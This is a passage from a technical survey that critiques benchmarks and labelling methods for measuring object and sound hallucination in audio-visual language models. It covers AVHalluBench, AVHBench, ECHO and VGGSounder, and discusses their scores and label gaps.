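The idea had looked promising four months earlier in *Parameter Efficient Audio Captioning with Faithful Guidance Using Audio-Text Shared Latent Representation*, where Sridhar, Guo and colleagues (2023) used a language model to add absent sounds to captions of 50 audio clips. CLAP gave the altered captions an average similarity of 0.36 to the originals, compared with 0.70 for faithful paraphrases. They also liked that CLAP is lenient when a caption confuses similar sounds. For example, "Horse is trotting" and "Someone is tapping on a surface" score 0.65. This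 leniency is a drawback for counting hallucinated objects, because a caption that invents a horse should not get partial credit just because tapping sounds like hoofbeats.

Without further training, CLAP did poorly at detecting Video-LLaMA's real errors. The two versions tested reached F1 scores of 52.9 and 52.2, against 40.3 for random guessing. The better one caught 84% of the hallucinated sentences but also flagged 220 correct ones in a test set of 500. After Nishimura and colleagues trained extra layers on 400 of their labelled sentences, the best F1 rose to 87.9. However, the training and test sentences all came from one model answering one question, so the detector may partly have learned Video-LLaMA's typical errors, such as reporting a trumpet when the sound is something else. Nishimura and colleagues did not test the detector on a second model.

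Hand labelling has a great advantage over any list of objects, because nobody has to name every object in advance. A person who hears a faint kettle will accept "kettle" even if it was never listed, and will also accept "puppy" for "dog". The drawback is that each label belongs to a sentence rather than to a clip. The next model will write different sentences about the same 1,000 clips, and someone will have to listen to all of them again. MS-COCO's labels belong to the photographs, so researchers can still use them on models built many years later. The 32% figure is now a historical result for an early model.

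### AVHalluBench

*CrossCheckGPT* (May 2024) presented AVHalluBench, a set of 175 videos from six existing datasets, including FAVDBench. The videos average 14 seconds, and about half contain speech and a third contain music. Annotators watched each video with its sound and wrote one description of what they heard and another of what they saw, instead of judging a model's sentences. To help them cover more, the researchers also showed them drafts by Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4V and told them to keep only objective details.

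More than one person described 39 of the videos, which allows a rare measurement of how complete such references are. GPT-4 split the descriptions into single facts and compared each fact with the other annotators' descriptions. Of 471 facts about sound, the other descriptions supported 64.6%, contradicted 10.8% and did not settle 24.6%. The figures for 913 visual facts were similar. So about a third of the facts in even a careful human description would count as unsupported if it were scored against another person's. Scoring a model against the same references would also count some correct facts as hallucinations.

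*CrossCheckGPT* scores captions without references, on the assumption that independent models rarely invent the same thing. Several other models each write ten descriptions of a clip. A language model then judges whether each description supports (0) or doesn't support (1) each sentence of the caption being tested. A sentence's score is the average of these judgments, with more weight given to models whose own descriptions agree with one another. If 63 of 70 descriptions don't mention a dog, a sentence about a dog scores 0.9 before weighting.

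The researchers compared this with the same procedure run on the human descriptions. For visual descriptions, the two versions ranked ten systems in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 89%, where 100% would mean identical rankings. For audio descriptions, with nine systems, the correlation was 72%. No person judged the captions, although the abstract describes the 89% as a correlation with human judgements. A simpler method, which checks a model only against its own repeated answers, reached 87% on the visual descriptions. With ten systems, a couple of neighbours in the ranking changing places could account for that difference.

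Agreement between models is weakest as evidence when the picture suggests a sound that isn't there, which is the case that matters most here. If a silent helicopter crossed the picture and several models reported rotor noise, their agreement would make the score treat the noise as real. The paper acknowledges that similar models may make similar mistakes, but discusses this in terms of shared training data rather than shared pictures. It also found that adding the picture lowered the hallucination scores of audio descriptions, from 68% to 41% for Video-LLaMA. Seeing the source of a sound must help, but part of that drop could come from models making the same guess from the same picture.

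For captions that mix sight and sound, the score is the lower of the audio and visual scores. A claim therefore passes if either the audio or the video supports it. This in effect applies the presence rule to whole statements.

Several limitations may explain why AVHalluBench did not become a common test. With 175 videos, small differences between models are mostly noise. Its scores are for sentences, so they don't give a rate of hallucinated objects. They also depend on which other models supply the descriptions, so a score from 2024 can't be compared with a new one unless someone keeps running the same ageing set of models. Scoring against the human descriptions would avoid this dependence but bring back the unsupported third.

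### Object sets from sound labels

Research on audio without pictures came closer to copying CHAIR. *Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2024) used AudioCaps, a set of ten-second clips for which crowd workers wrote about 46,000 captions. The clips come from AudioSet, a large collection of YouTube clips with sound-event labels. Kuan and colleagues merged the labels and captions, as CHAIR does for photographs, so the ground-truth object set for a clip contains its AudioSet labels and every noun in its human captions.

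Their version of the score, ECHO, has two rates that correspond to CHAIR's C_I and C_S. ECHO_I is calculated per object mention and ECHO_S per caption. A third figure, Cover, is the share of ground-truth objects that the caption mentions.

They also asked POPE-style yes/no questions, such as "Is there a sound of [object]?", with 15,110 about labelled sounds and as many about absent ones. The table below shows results for the adversarial version, in which the absent sounds are ones that often accompany the real ones. The last row is a comparison system in which a specialised captioning model wrote captions and ChatGPT answered the questions from those captions and a transcript of any speech.

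| Model | ECHO_I | ECHO_S | Yes/no accuracy | Absent sounds correctly denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-Chat-7B | 27.8% | 50.3% | 56.0% | 11.8% |
| SALMONN-7B | 33.1% | 54.9% | 60.3% | 21.3% |
| SALMONN-13B | 43.8% | 69.3% | 60.4% | 21.3% |
| LTU-AS-7B | 91.9% | 98.9% | 50.1% | 40.6% |
| Captioner with ChatGPT | 27.4% | 47.7% | 70.7% | 79.6% |

Kuan and colleagues conclude that most of the audio models caption about as well as a specialised system but fail at yes/no questions about sounds. Qwen-Audio-Chat answered yes 93.5% of the time, although half of the correct answers were no. Kuan and colleagues argue that the models have trouble understanding the questions rather than processing the audio, and some evidence supports this. Telling SALMONN-7B to focus on the audio before answering raised its F1 by 32 points when the absent sounds were chosen at random, but similar instructions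 made LTU-AS worse. A yes/no score therefore depends heavily on a model's tendency to answer no.

Performing as well as a specialised system is a low standard, however, when about half of that system's captions contain a supposed hallucination. Some of these are probably not hallucinations. ECHO counts every noun in a caption as an object, whereas CHAIR ignores any word outside its 80 categories, so wording affects ECHO scores much more. When GPT-4 was used to identify hallucinated objects from the same labels and captions, SALMONN-13B's ECHO_I fell from 43.8% to 22.4%. The model's rate also varied widely with the prompt, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points across five ways of asking for a description.

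The models in all of these studies are now outdated, but the weakness with absent sounds persisted in later models. In April 2026, *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding* reported results on 1,000 questions about 300 first-person videos. On questions about absent sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni was right 27.3% of the time for sounds that the camera wearer might have made and 39.5% for background sounds. For sounds that were present, it scored 56.2% and 63.4%, respectively.

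The labels behind those figures call for caution because Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the models under test, wrote the descriptions of the soundtracks. A second language model turned these descriptions, along with human notes on the wearer's actions, into questions and answers, and people then removed redundant or badly formed questions. If Qwen2.5-Omni described a hiss that wasn't in the soundtrack, a later answer confirming the hiss could count as correct.

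### Newer models on AudioSet Strong

In *From Attention to Semantics*, Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026) avoid loose nouns by working with sound events. They use AudioSet Strong, a subset of AudioSet with more detailed labels, and DCASE2019, a set of artificial ten-second mixtures of household sounds from only ten classes. The language model inside each audio model extracts the events from a description and maps them to the dataset's classes. Any event that fits no class is ignored. The remaining events count as hallucinated if none of the clip's labels support them.

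Sun and colleagues require classes to match exactly on DCASE2019. On AudioSet, which arranges its classes in a hierarchy, they also accept a match if one class contains the other. This lets some guesses pass, such as "goat" or "dog" when the label is only "animal".

The choice of matching rule has a large effect on the measured hallucination rate. Sun and colleagues scored the same set of descriptions from one model under several rules. The share of events counted as hallucinated was 14.9% when they accepted events either more general or more specific than the label, 19.8% when they accepted only more general ones, and 36.0% when they accepted only more specific ones.

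Their main aim was to detect hallucinations from the model's internal states. For each event in a description, the method finds the moments of audio that the model attended to most while writing about it. It then retrieves text whose internal representation is similar to that of those moments. In one example, a model reported flowing water and a bleating goat, but the retrieved text matched only the water. The method counts an event as hallucinated if too little of the retrieved text matches it.

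They tested three models on 500 clips from each dataset. The table gives the share of events that were hallucinated according to the labels, and F1 scores for detecting them.

| Dataset and model | Hallucinated events | F1 | F1 of best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet Strong, Audio Flamingo 3 | 38.7% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| AudioSet Strong, Qwen2.5-Omni | 31.1% | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| AudioSet Strong, Step-Audio 2 mini | 23.8% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
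| DCASE2019, Audio Flamingo 3 | 2.7% | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| DCASE2019, Qwen2.5-Omni | 13.4% | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| DCASE2019, Step-Audio 2 mini | 9.0% | 0.54 | 0.48 |

These F1 scores are probably too favourable. Sun and colleagues state in an appendix that they selected the clips after inspecting outcomes and that the results are not an independent test. The hallucination rates also suggest that the scores are inflated. In the detection test on AudioSet Strong, 51.0% of Audio Flamingo 3's descriptions contained a hallucinated event, compared with 34.0% in a second experiment on another 500 clips from the same pool. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain that gap.

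The second experiment tried to remove the hallucinations by silencing the audio behind each suspect event, sparing the audio behind events that seem real, and having the model describe the clip again. For Audio Flamingo 3 on AudioSet Strong, ECHO_I fell from 22.7% to 14.9%, while coverage of the labelled sounds rose slightly, from 31.8% to 34.1%. For Step-Audio 2 mini, ECHO_I barely changed, from 19.7% to 19.4%, and coverage fell by almost three points. These scores share a name with those of Kuan and colleagues but cannot be compared with them, because the vocabularies and matching rules differ.

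All three models hallucinate much less on DCASE2019, possibly in part because its labels are more complete. Someone who mixes a clip from separate recordings knows which sounds it contains, so few labels should be missing. But the dataset has only ten classes, so most of what a model might invent is excluded before scoring, which would also lower the rate. The published figures do not separate these explanations.

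### What a list of sounds leaves out

Kuan et al. and Sun et al. gave their models only audio, so they needed labels only for which sounds occur. Whether a dog was visible, for example, made no difference. Sound labels alone are not enough when a model also receives the picture.

The earlier caption about the man chopping carrots mentions a man, carrots, a knife, a cat, a kettle and a radio. The clip's sound labels might cover only the knife on the board and the whistling kettle. Under those labels, four of the six mentions count as hallucinated, a rate of 67%, compared with 17% under the presence rule and 50% under the channel rule. Three of those four (the man, the carrots and the cat) are in plain view. A claim that a steaming kettle stands behind the man would also pass, because the labels include a kettle but don't record whether or where it is visible.

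Restricting the check to phrases about sound would correctly reject the meowing cat, but it would not show whether the model mistook another noise for a meow or inferred the meow from the picture. Telling these apart requires knowing that the cat was visible and silent. AudioCaps takes its clips from videos, but its captions and labels record only the sound.

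## Questions and swapped soundtracks: AVHBench and a captioning test of 2026

To mark a meow in a caption as false, an evaluator needs a record that the cat is visible but silent. Kim and colleagues made such records for 2,136 short clips and used them to build AVHBench, which appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. It is now the most widely used test of hallucination in audio-visual language models.

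The published version has 5,302 questions with yes/no answers and 1,106 reference captions. (In the introduction to their preprint, Kim and colleagues gave 5,816 and 1,238, but the preprint's own breakdown by task adds up to the published figures.)

### Four tasks

The table shows an example of each task. All four come from one clip, in which a dog plays with a duck while birds chirp off screen.

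| Task | Question or instruction | Correct answer | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-driven video hallucination | "Is the chirping bird visible in the video?" | No | 1,136 |
| Video-driven audio hallucination | "Is the dog making sound in the audio?" | No | 2,290 |
| Audio-visual matching | "Are the contexts of audio and visual content matching?" | Yes | 1,876 |
| Audio-visual captioning | "Describe what you see and hear" | A one-sentence caption | 1,106 |

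In each of the first three tasks, the correct answer is yes for half of the questions. The first two tasks apply the channel rule, which requires claims about sight and claims about sound to each be true on their own. When the correct answer is no, the questions in the first task are always about something audible but off screen, and those in the second are about something visible but silent.

### How Kim and colleagues made the labels

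The clips come from the test sets of AudioCaps and VALOR, a dataset with captions that describe both picture and sound. An image-tagging program lists what is visible in each clip. GPT-4 then compares these tags with the human caption and sorts the objects into visible sound sources, visible silent objects and unseen sound sources. Its instructions are to count a sound source in the caption as visible if the tags include something similar, and as off screen if they don't. So if the tagging program misses a small dog, the dog's barking is labelled as off screen until a person corrects it.

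People checked this sorting, and three annotators then checked the questions that a program generated from it. One reviewed the automatic answers, another reviewed a set in which about 10% of the answers were deliberately wrong, and the third answered from scratch. All three agreed on 94.4% of the questions, and a majority vote decided the rest. About a fifth of the automatic answers needed correction.

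Some doubtful cases remain in AVHBench. The human caption for the duck clip begins "A duck quacking followed by a dog", which suggests that the dog can be heard, but the benchmark's correct answer is that the dog makes no sound. In another published example, the list gives "woman" as the unseen source of a crowd's clapping.

The annotators' job was mainly to correct wrong entries, so an object missing from both the tags and the caption could easily stay missing from the lists. This doesn't affect the yes/no questions, since none of them is about an unlisted object, but it would matter to anyone who used the lists to count hallucinated objects in captions.

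Ordinary clips contain few off-screen sounds, so Kim and colleagues made 1,030 of the clips by replacing one video's soundtrack with another's and left the other 1,106 unchanged. Swapping takes little effort and can produce any number of silent visible objects and off-screen sounds. It also supplies the "no" cases for the matching task. Because they chose the new soundtracks at random, a street scene could in principle receive the sound of another street, so the annotators have to discard ambiguous pairs.

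The captioning task seems to use only the unaltered clips. AVHBench has 1,106 unaltered clips and 1,106 captions, and none of the swapped clips shown in the paper has a caption. Models therefore caption videos in which the picture is often a good guide to the sound.

### Scores in 2026

The first six models that Kim and colleagues tested did little better than guessing, and some did worse. Video-LLaMA answered yes to almost every question. PandaGPT, the best of the six on the first two tasks, scored 58.5% and 61.3% on them.

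Newer models do much better, except at matching. In March 2026, Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani tested several of them in *MoD-DPO*, along with a training method meant to reduce cross-modal hallucination. The method trains a model to keep its answer when the irrelevant channel is corrupted and change it when the relevant channel is. The table gives accuracy in percent, with PandaGPT's original scores for comparison. Guessing would give 50%.

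| Model | Is it visible? | Is it making sound? | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT | 58.5 | 61.3 | 51.2 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 83.4 | 74.5 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 84.2 | 77.4 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 83.5 | 76.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni after the extra training | 88.2 | 83.4 | 69.7 |

On questions about sound, Qwen3-Omni answered 94.9% correctly when the answer was yes but 58.0% when it was no, a large gap that the averages hide. (The table in *MoD-DPO* labels these figures precision and recall, but Kim and colleagues describe them as the shares of yes and no questions answered correctly, which fits the fact that they average to the accuracy.) The model therefore wrongly reported a sound for about two in five visible but silent objects.

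Qwen3-Omni and Qwen2.5-Omni had similar scores on the matching task (58.5% and 54.7%), but Qwen3-Omni almost always answered yes and Qwen2.5-Omni almost always answered no.

In *MAD* (January 2026), Chung, Kim and colleagues measured 80.7% and 73.0% for Qwen2.5-Omni on the first two tasks, about four points below the figures in the table. Their method, which adjusts the model's word choices according to the channel a question concerns, raised these scores by 3.7 and 5.7 points. Because scores for the same model vary this much between papers, an improvement of that size is only convincing when the same researchers tested the model with and without the method.

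A model may also answer correctly based on the wrong evidence. Ra, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation*, took clips from AVHBench and replaced the channel the question was about, so that the correct answer changed. They then counted how often a model answered both versions correctly, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Three models averaged 59.7% when they received only the relevant channel and 44.0% when they received both. When the researchers replaced the irrelevant channel instead, 17.0% of the answers changed, although none should have.

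Selvakumar and colleagues make a different complaint, that AVHBench's pictures do not mislead models enough. On the questions about sound, they report 75.6% accuracy with the video and 73.0% without it. If the picture caused many hallucinations, removing it should raise accuracy. But half of these questions concern objects that are both visible and audible, where seeing the object makes the correct answer easier. The picture could therefore cause many errors on the other half and still leave the average almost unchanged. Kim and colleagues also found that some models did better without the picture. VideoLLaMA2, for example, rose from 74.2% to 79.8%.

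### What the questions cannot show

AVHBench has no questions about objects that are missing from both the video and the audio. The earlier caption about the man chopping carrots wrongly described the cat as meowing and the kettle as visible, and it mentioned a radio that was neither seen nor heard. AVHBench could include "Is the cat making sound in the audio?" and "Is the kettle visible in the video?", because the cat is in the picture and the kettle is on the soundtrack, but it would never include a question about the radio. A count of absent objects under the presence rule would include the radio but miss the other two errors.

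AVHBench covers errors that a simple object count misses, and these errors are common in practice. This is the best argument for the benchmark, and also the reason it can't replace an object count.

Like POPE's questions, these reveal little about what a model would mention unprompted. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that answering questions and writing captions are fairly separate skills. Of the six models they tested, ChatBridge wrote the most accurate captions according to GPT-4, but answered only 32.8% of the questions about sound correctly. PandaGPT did best on those questions but ranked fourth in caption accuracy.

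Some of the questions may also be too easy. The silent objects in the published examples include a bed, a bush and snow. A model could guess that a bed makes no sound without watching or hearing the clip.

Two related benchmarks cover more kinds of questions but keep the yes/no or multiple-choice format. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (Leng, Xing and colleagues, 2024) provides CMM, a set of 2,400 questions. Some ask about things absent from both the audio and the video, such as trees that a model might infer from birdsong. *SVHalluc* has 2,405 questions about speech in cooking videos. Most of the open models tested scored close to chance when asked whether the speech described the picture, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93.1%.

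### The captioning task

The fourth task requires free descriptions, but Kim and colleagues score them by comparing texts, not by counting objects. They use the similarity scores METEOR and CIDEr, and GAVIE-A, for which GPT-4 rates a caption's accuracy from 0 to 10. GPT-4 sees the reference caption but not the clip.

The references are single sentences that GPT-4 drafted from existing captions and people corrected. They leave out a lot. The sample caption for the duck clip, "A black dog playing with a duck on a lawn", doesn't mention any sound, so if a model correctly reported the birdsong, GPT-4 could not verify it.

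The three scores also give conflicting results. Among the six original models, OneLLM came second on CIDEr but last on METEOR and GAVIE-A. Fine-tuning Video-LLaMA on automatically generated AVHBench questions raised its CIDEr from 9.5 to 33.1 but lowered its METEOR from 14.0 to 11.9. Its accuracy on the visibility questions rose by 29 points, while its GAVIE-A score rose only from 2.29 to 3.54.

GAVIE-A comes closest to measuring hallucination, but readers can't tell from a score of 3.54 how many objects, if any, a model invented. The sample instructions also present captions from five models together, so a caption's score may depend on the others.

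Later researchers have mostly ignored this task. Chaubey and colleagues report the three yes/no tasks, and Chung and colleagues report only the first two.

### Answering the questions from a caption

*TAC*, from February 2026, uses AVHBench's checked answers to score captions. First, an audio model lists the sounds in a clip with their start and end times. A vision-language model then uses this list and the video frames to write a detailed caption. Finally, a text-only model answers the AVHBench questions from the caption alone.

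The researchers ran the same procedure on captions from two other models. Gemini 3 Pro answered the questions in all three cases, so differences in accuracy should come from the captions.

| Source of the captions | Is it visible? | Is it making sound? | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaMA 2 | 70.4% | 46.2% | 53.1% |
| video-SALMONN 2 | 71.2% | 41.4% | 55.7% |
| The *TAC* pipeline | 81.7% | 76.6% | 61.6% |

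The paper reports large gains over PandaGPT and other models from the original test, but its results are about level with those of Qwen3-Omni, which answered directly from the clips. That is still impressive for a text model working only from a caption. The gap of 30 points or more on sound shows how much the choice of captioner matters.

As a measure of hallucination, the procedure has two advantages over GAVIE-A. People have checked the answers, and the answers treat sight and sound separately. But it penalizes omissions as well as false claims. If a caption doesn't mention that a visible dog is barking, the text model will probably answer no, and the caption loses a point even if everything in it is true. An empty caption would score about 50% on the first two tasks if the text model answered no whenever it lacked evidence.

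Two of the captioners scored below 50% on sound. Omissions alone can't easily explain scores this low unless the text model often failed to give a clear answer, so their captions probably attributed sounds to many silent objects. Reporting accuracy on the "no" questions separately would estimate such errors directly, but it would still miss invented objects that no question asks about, such as a radio.

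### Five hundred clips and one instruction

Selvakumar and colleagues tested free captions because they think models can often answer multiple-choice and yes/no questions by superficial pattern matching. In April 2026 they gave models 500 AudioCaps clips with the instruction "describe what you see and hear". Half of the clips had their original soundtracks, and half had soundtracks from other clips.

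They chose the swaps more carefully than Kim and colleagues had. GPT-4.1 described each picture, and the researchers corrected the descriptions where necessary. An embedding model turned these descriptions and the human sound captions into vectors. A matching algorithm then assigned one soundtrack to each video to minimize the total similarity, and the researchers kept the 250 least similar pairs. In one pair, a black bird sits on a wire while a man talks and water runs.

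When the researchers prevented Qwen2.5-Omni from using the audio while it described the sounds in ordinary clips, its score fell by only about 10%, because it could infer most of the sounds from the picture. A good caption of an unaltered clip is thus weak evidence that a model used the audio. Swapping the soundtrack solves this problem because the picture no longer matches the sound.

Swapped clips have the disadvantage of being unusual. A siren from outside the frame is normal in a street scene, but a baby crying over footage of a helicopter above a city is not. A person might assume that such a clip had been badly edited. The results show how models handle conflicting sound and images, but they don't measure the error rate on ordinary video.

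The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave each caption one score from 0 to 1 for the sound and another for the picture. To test the judge, two graduate students rated 200 of the captions. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.816 for sound and 0.732 for the picture.

This agreement is good, and it shows that the judge compares texts much as people do when they use the same scoring guide. The students saw only the texts, not the clips, so their ratings can't show whether the reference descriptions were complete. Half of the 200 captions also came from swapped clips, where scores were much lower, and such a clear split makes it easier to agree on a ranking.

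Qwen2.5-Omni's sound descriptions scored 60% on the original clips and 23% on the swapped clips. The paper reports a largest relative drop of 56%, but a fall from 60% to 23% is a relative drop of 62%. MiniCPM-o 2.6 and VideoLLaMA 2.1 also scored low on the swapped clips, at 22.1% and 34.1% respectively.

### What the model had registered

The researchers then looked for the missing sounds inside the model. They took the internal representation of every audio token at each layer and applied the step that normally turns the final representation into a word. The resulting words included "drill", "engine", "horse" and "keyboard", and some were in Chinese. The judge compared these words with the reference captions and found that they covered 61.4% of the sounds in the swapped clips.

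The gap between 61.4% and 23% suggests that the model recognizes many sounds but doesn't report them, though part of the gap must come from how the two figures are calculated. The first is the share of real sounds that appear anywhere among the decoded words. Each clip yields many words, and wrong ones aren't penalized. The second figure also penalizes false sounds.

Another experiment gives better evidence. When the researchers blocked the model's access to the video in its last layers, its descriptions of the sound in swapped clips improved by about 50% in relative terms. For example, when given a clip of a dog chasing a chicken with the sound of typing, VideoLLaMA normally reported barking, but it reported typing when the video was blocked. The information about the sound was therefore available to the model, and the video was interfering with its use.

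### One score for omissions and inventions

Selvakumar and colleagues argue that methods for scoring image captions, such as CHAIR, do not transfer to video. They think these engineered methods can't evaluate changes over time or relations between sound and picture.

They are right that an object count is not enough to measure how faithful a caption is overall, because a list of objects doesn't record whether a man laughed before or after a baby cried. But one can decide whether a caption names an absent object without knowing the order of events, so their argument doesn't rule out an object count, and their own score is not a substitute for it.

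The problem is clearest in their example of a street scene with a silent car, a silent dog and an off-screen ambulance siren. The table compares three possible captions, with fidelity scores estimated from the examples in the judge's instructions.

| What the caption says about sound | Likely fidelity | Real sounds missed | False sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A siren wails and a dog barks | about 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
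| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A car engine runs and a dog barks | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The second and third captions get the same score, although one contains no false sounds and the other contains two. The first scores much higher than the second despite its invented bark. This scoring is reasonable for testing whether a model noticed the siren, which is what would matter in a self-driving car, but it is useless for measuring how often models invent things.

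The published examples have the same problem. For a clip of a man speaking while paper crumples, one caption reported only the crinkling of plastic wrap. The judge accepted this as the paper, noted that the man was missing, and gave 0.5. For a clip of horses, another caption reported cracking wood, growls and grunts. The judge accepted the grunts as the horses, noted that the trotting was missing and the wood invented, and also gave 0.5. In the judge's instructions, a caption that adds wind to a car engine gets 0.80, while one that describes a repeatedly revving engine as starting up gets 0.70. These examples direct the judge to penalize an imprecise description more than an invented sound. The fall from 60% to 23% must include both missed and invented sounds, in unknown proportions. Judges that work from lists of events can report the two separately.

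The instructions are more lenient about visual details missing from the reference than about the unlisted wind. In one example, a caption mentions a computer, a clock and a bulletin board, while the reference mentions only "an office-like room". The example's explanation calls these details accurate, although nothing in the reference confirms them. If a captioning model invented the clock, the judge could not detect the error.

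To count objects, the researchers would at least have to choose one convention. They could try a count with the human sound captions and corrected picture description they already have for each clip. But the wind outside the car and the clock would still count as false, even if the clock was really on the wall.

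## VGGSound and VGGSounder: what audio-visual class labels record

Classification datasets seem to avoid the gaps in written reference descriptions because they have a fixed list of classes, much like MS-COCO's 80 categories, and thousands of clips already labeled by people or programs. Jung and colleagues built their substitute benchmark from two of these datasets, VGGSound and AudioSet.

A class label carries less information than an MS-COCO label, though. When every clip has exactly one label, the label identifies one class the clip belongs to but doesn't rule out the others. The label "chopping food" would be correct for the clip of the man chopping carrots, but it wouldn't show whether the clip also contains a cat, a whistling kettle or a radio. A classifier that answered "cat" would be marked wrong even if there were a cat in the clip. This is a nuisance when comparing classifiers,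 but a much bigger problem when counting hallucinations, because the labels must be complete for a missing label to mean a missing object.

### How VGGSound got its labels

VGGSound consists of about 200,000 ten-second YouTube clips, each labelled with one of 309 classes. The test set has 15,446 clips. *VGGSound* (2020) describes a largely automatic four-stage pipeline, designed to build a large dataset with few wrong labels and little manual work. The first stage drew up a list of sound classes and collected YouTube videos for each. Image classifiers then searched the videos for frames that showed the source of the sound, and audio classifiers filtered out clips with ambient noise. Finally, people checked a sample from each class and kept the class only if at least half of the sample was correct.

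Much of the dataset's appeal comes from the image check, which in principle makes the source of every labelled sound both visible and audible. But as Zverev and colleagues note, the check only ensures that the class appears in the clip's middle frame. An image classifier can detect a violin in that frame, but not whether it is the one playing. The final check applied to whole classes, so a class could pass with many wrong clips.

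No stage of the pipeline recorded what a clip contained besides its labelled class. The makers tried to avoid clips that fit several classes, without much success. Zverev and colleagues found a clip in which a man speaks before the video cuts to a cannon firing, and another in which a donkey brays while somebody plays the violin. They also found that some classes are synonyms, such as "dog barking" and "dog bow-wow", or "timpani" and "tympani", so a model can identify a sound correctly and still lose a point for choosing the other name.

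### AudioSet and the ratings Google left out

AudioSet allows several labels per clip. Google, which made the dataset, lists 2.1 million clips and 527 classes. (The comparison in VGGSounder lists 537 classes, probably a misprint.) *Audio Set* (Gemmeke, Ellis and colleagues, 2017) describes a slightly smaller first release of 1,789,621 clips, with an average of 2.7 labels per clip.

Raters watched each ten-second clip with its soundtrack and marked each proposed sound as present, not present or unsure. Three raters voted on each clip, or two if they agreed on everything. They were unanimous in 76.2% of votes, but agreement was very low for some classes, including "Boiling" and "Bicycle". Gemmeke and colleagues checked for errors and found that one of the main causes was that raters differed in whether they noticed faint sounds. Raters also found the task far more difficult when the sound was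 played without the picture. The labels therefore describe what people hear while watching the video, which may include a few sounds that the picture suggested to them.

For each clip, raters saw only the labels that an automatic system had nominated, for example because YouTube's own annotations or the video's title suggested them. The exceptions were "Speech" and "Music", which Google asked about for almost every clip. If the title of a cooking video doesn't mention a kettle and no other method suggests one, raters aren't asked whether they hear a kettle whistle.

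Raters confirmed 49% of the nominations from YouTube's annotation system and 41% of those from searches of titles and other metadata. They must have rejected most of the rest, and each rejection is a person's judgement that a particular sound is absent, which is what a hallucination count needs. However, the public release contains only the "present" ratings, so users cannot tell whether a missing AudioSet label means that raters listened for the sound and rejected it or that they were never asked about it.

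Google has since filled a small part of this gap by publishing more precise labels for 16,996 clips of the evaluation set. For some of these clips, it also labelled sounds that people had confirmed were absent. These absence labels cover about 150 excerpts per class and favour clips that were hard for a classifier. They would make good yes/no questions, but they are less useful for checking a caption that names six sounds, because each label covers one class in one excerpt and leaves the other five sounds unresolved.

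AudioSet's classes are also sounds rather than things. Gemmeke and colleagues wanted people to be able to tell the classes apart by ear, so they preferred "thump" to "bare foot stamping on a wooden floor". The sound of somebody crashing into a closed sliding door should be labelled "Smash" or "Thump", because "Sliding door" means the sound of a door sliding. "Hiss" appears under cats, steam and onomatopoeia in the class hierarchy, so a clip with that label doesn't necessarily contain a cat.

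### Relabelling the test clips

Zverev and colleagues built VGGSounder to repair VGGSound's test set. They allowed several labels per clip and recorded for each label whether the class is audible, visible or both.

For VGGSounder, four computer vision researchers first labelled a gold set, a small group of clips annotated with special care. They labelled randomly chosen test clips until every class had appeared at least once, which took 417 clips, and settled disagreements by majority vote. The instructions required close attention to detail. For example, if country music played in the background, the annotators had to try to identify every instrument in it.

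A complete check of 309 classes in two channels takes 618 yes/no decisions per clip, which would have been too much work for all 15,446 clips. The researchers therefore used four classifiers trained on VGGSound and two Gemini models to propose a shorter list of labels for each clip. They always added a few common classes, such as wind noise, birdsong and a man speaking. This gave about 30 proposals per clip, which included 93% of the labels in the gold set.

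Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then marked each proposal as audible, visible, both or neither, and could add missing classes. Each batch of 20 clips contained two from the gold set as catch trials, and the researchers rejected batches with an F1 score below 25% on those two. This is a low threshold, because a worker who ticks four labels for a clip with four correct labels needs only one right to score 25% and pass.

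At least three workers labelled each clip, and the researchers again merged their answers by majority vote. Finally, they applied 25 rules that add a synonym or a more general class, so a quacking duck also counts as a squawking bird.

Majority voting makes labels less complete. In the idealized case where workers independently notice a faint object half the time, a majority vote among three misses it half the time, while MS-COCO's rule of accepting an object if any of eight workers marks it almost never does. Majority voting also filters out careless labels, which may matter more for a classification test. But in a hallucination count, a model that correctly reports a faint sound is penalized if two of the three workers overlooked it.

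The 93% figure is measured against a gold set that four researchers settled by vote, so the missing 7% doesn't include sounds that only one of them heard.

In June 2026 the VGGSounder team released revised labels. They replaced the majority vote with the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates how reliable each crowd annotator is and weights the votes accordingly, and had volunteers recheck 3,616 doubtful clips. The new method deleted too many labels for wind and speech, so the team asked Gemini 3.5 Flash which of these to restore and accepted its suggestions after a check. The total fell from 41,173 annotations to 37,395. A larger share of the remaining labels match the experts' gold set, but their F1 score against it, averaged over classes, is still only 0.68.

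### What the audit found

*VGGSounder* (Zverev et al., 2025) reports a problem with 48.43% of VGGSound's test clips but describes that problem in two different ways. In the main text, these clips have misaligned channels, meaning that the labelled class is only audible or only visible. In the appendix, the same figure covers clips with either a wrong label or misaligned channels.

The gold set suggests that the appendix is right. The original label was absent altogether in 102 of its 417 clips (24.46%) and apparently only audible or only visible in another 61 (about 15%). Together these make 39%, which is reasonably close to 48%, while misalignment alone is far below it. The published counts contain some overlap or a slip, because with the 283 labels marked correct they add up to 446 clips. The 39% and 48% figures also come from different people, since four researchers voted on the gold set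 but a single expert checked the original labels of the full test set.

Some of the "absent" labels may be correct ones that nobody could confirm. VGGSound has separate classes for the warbler, the wood thrush and the Baltimore oriole, and four computer vision researchers may not recognize an oriole by ear. But this is unlikely to explain a quarter of the labels.

In the gold set, the original label was the only class present in just 17% of the clips, and the annotators added an average of 1.39 labels per clip. A model whose captions named every class the annotators found and nothing else would average about 0.75 mentions per clip that match the original label and 1.39 that do not. Scoring against the original labels would count those 1.39 as hallucinations and give this perfect model a C_I of about 65%.

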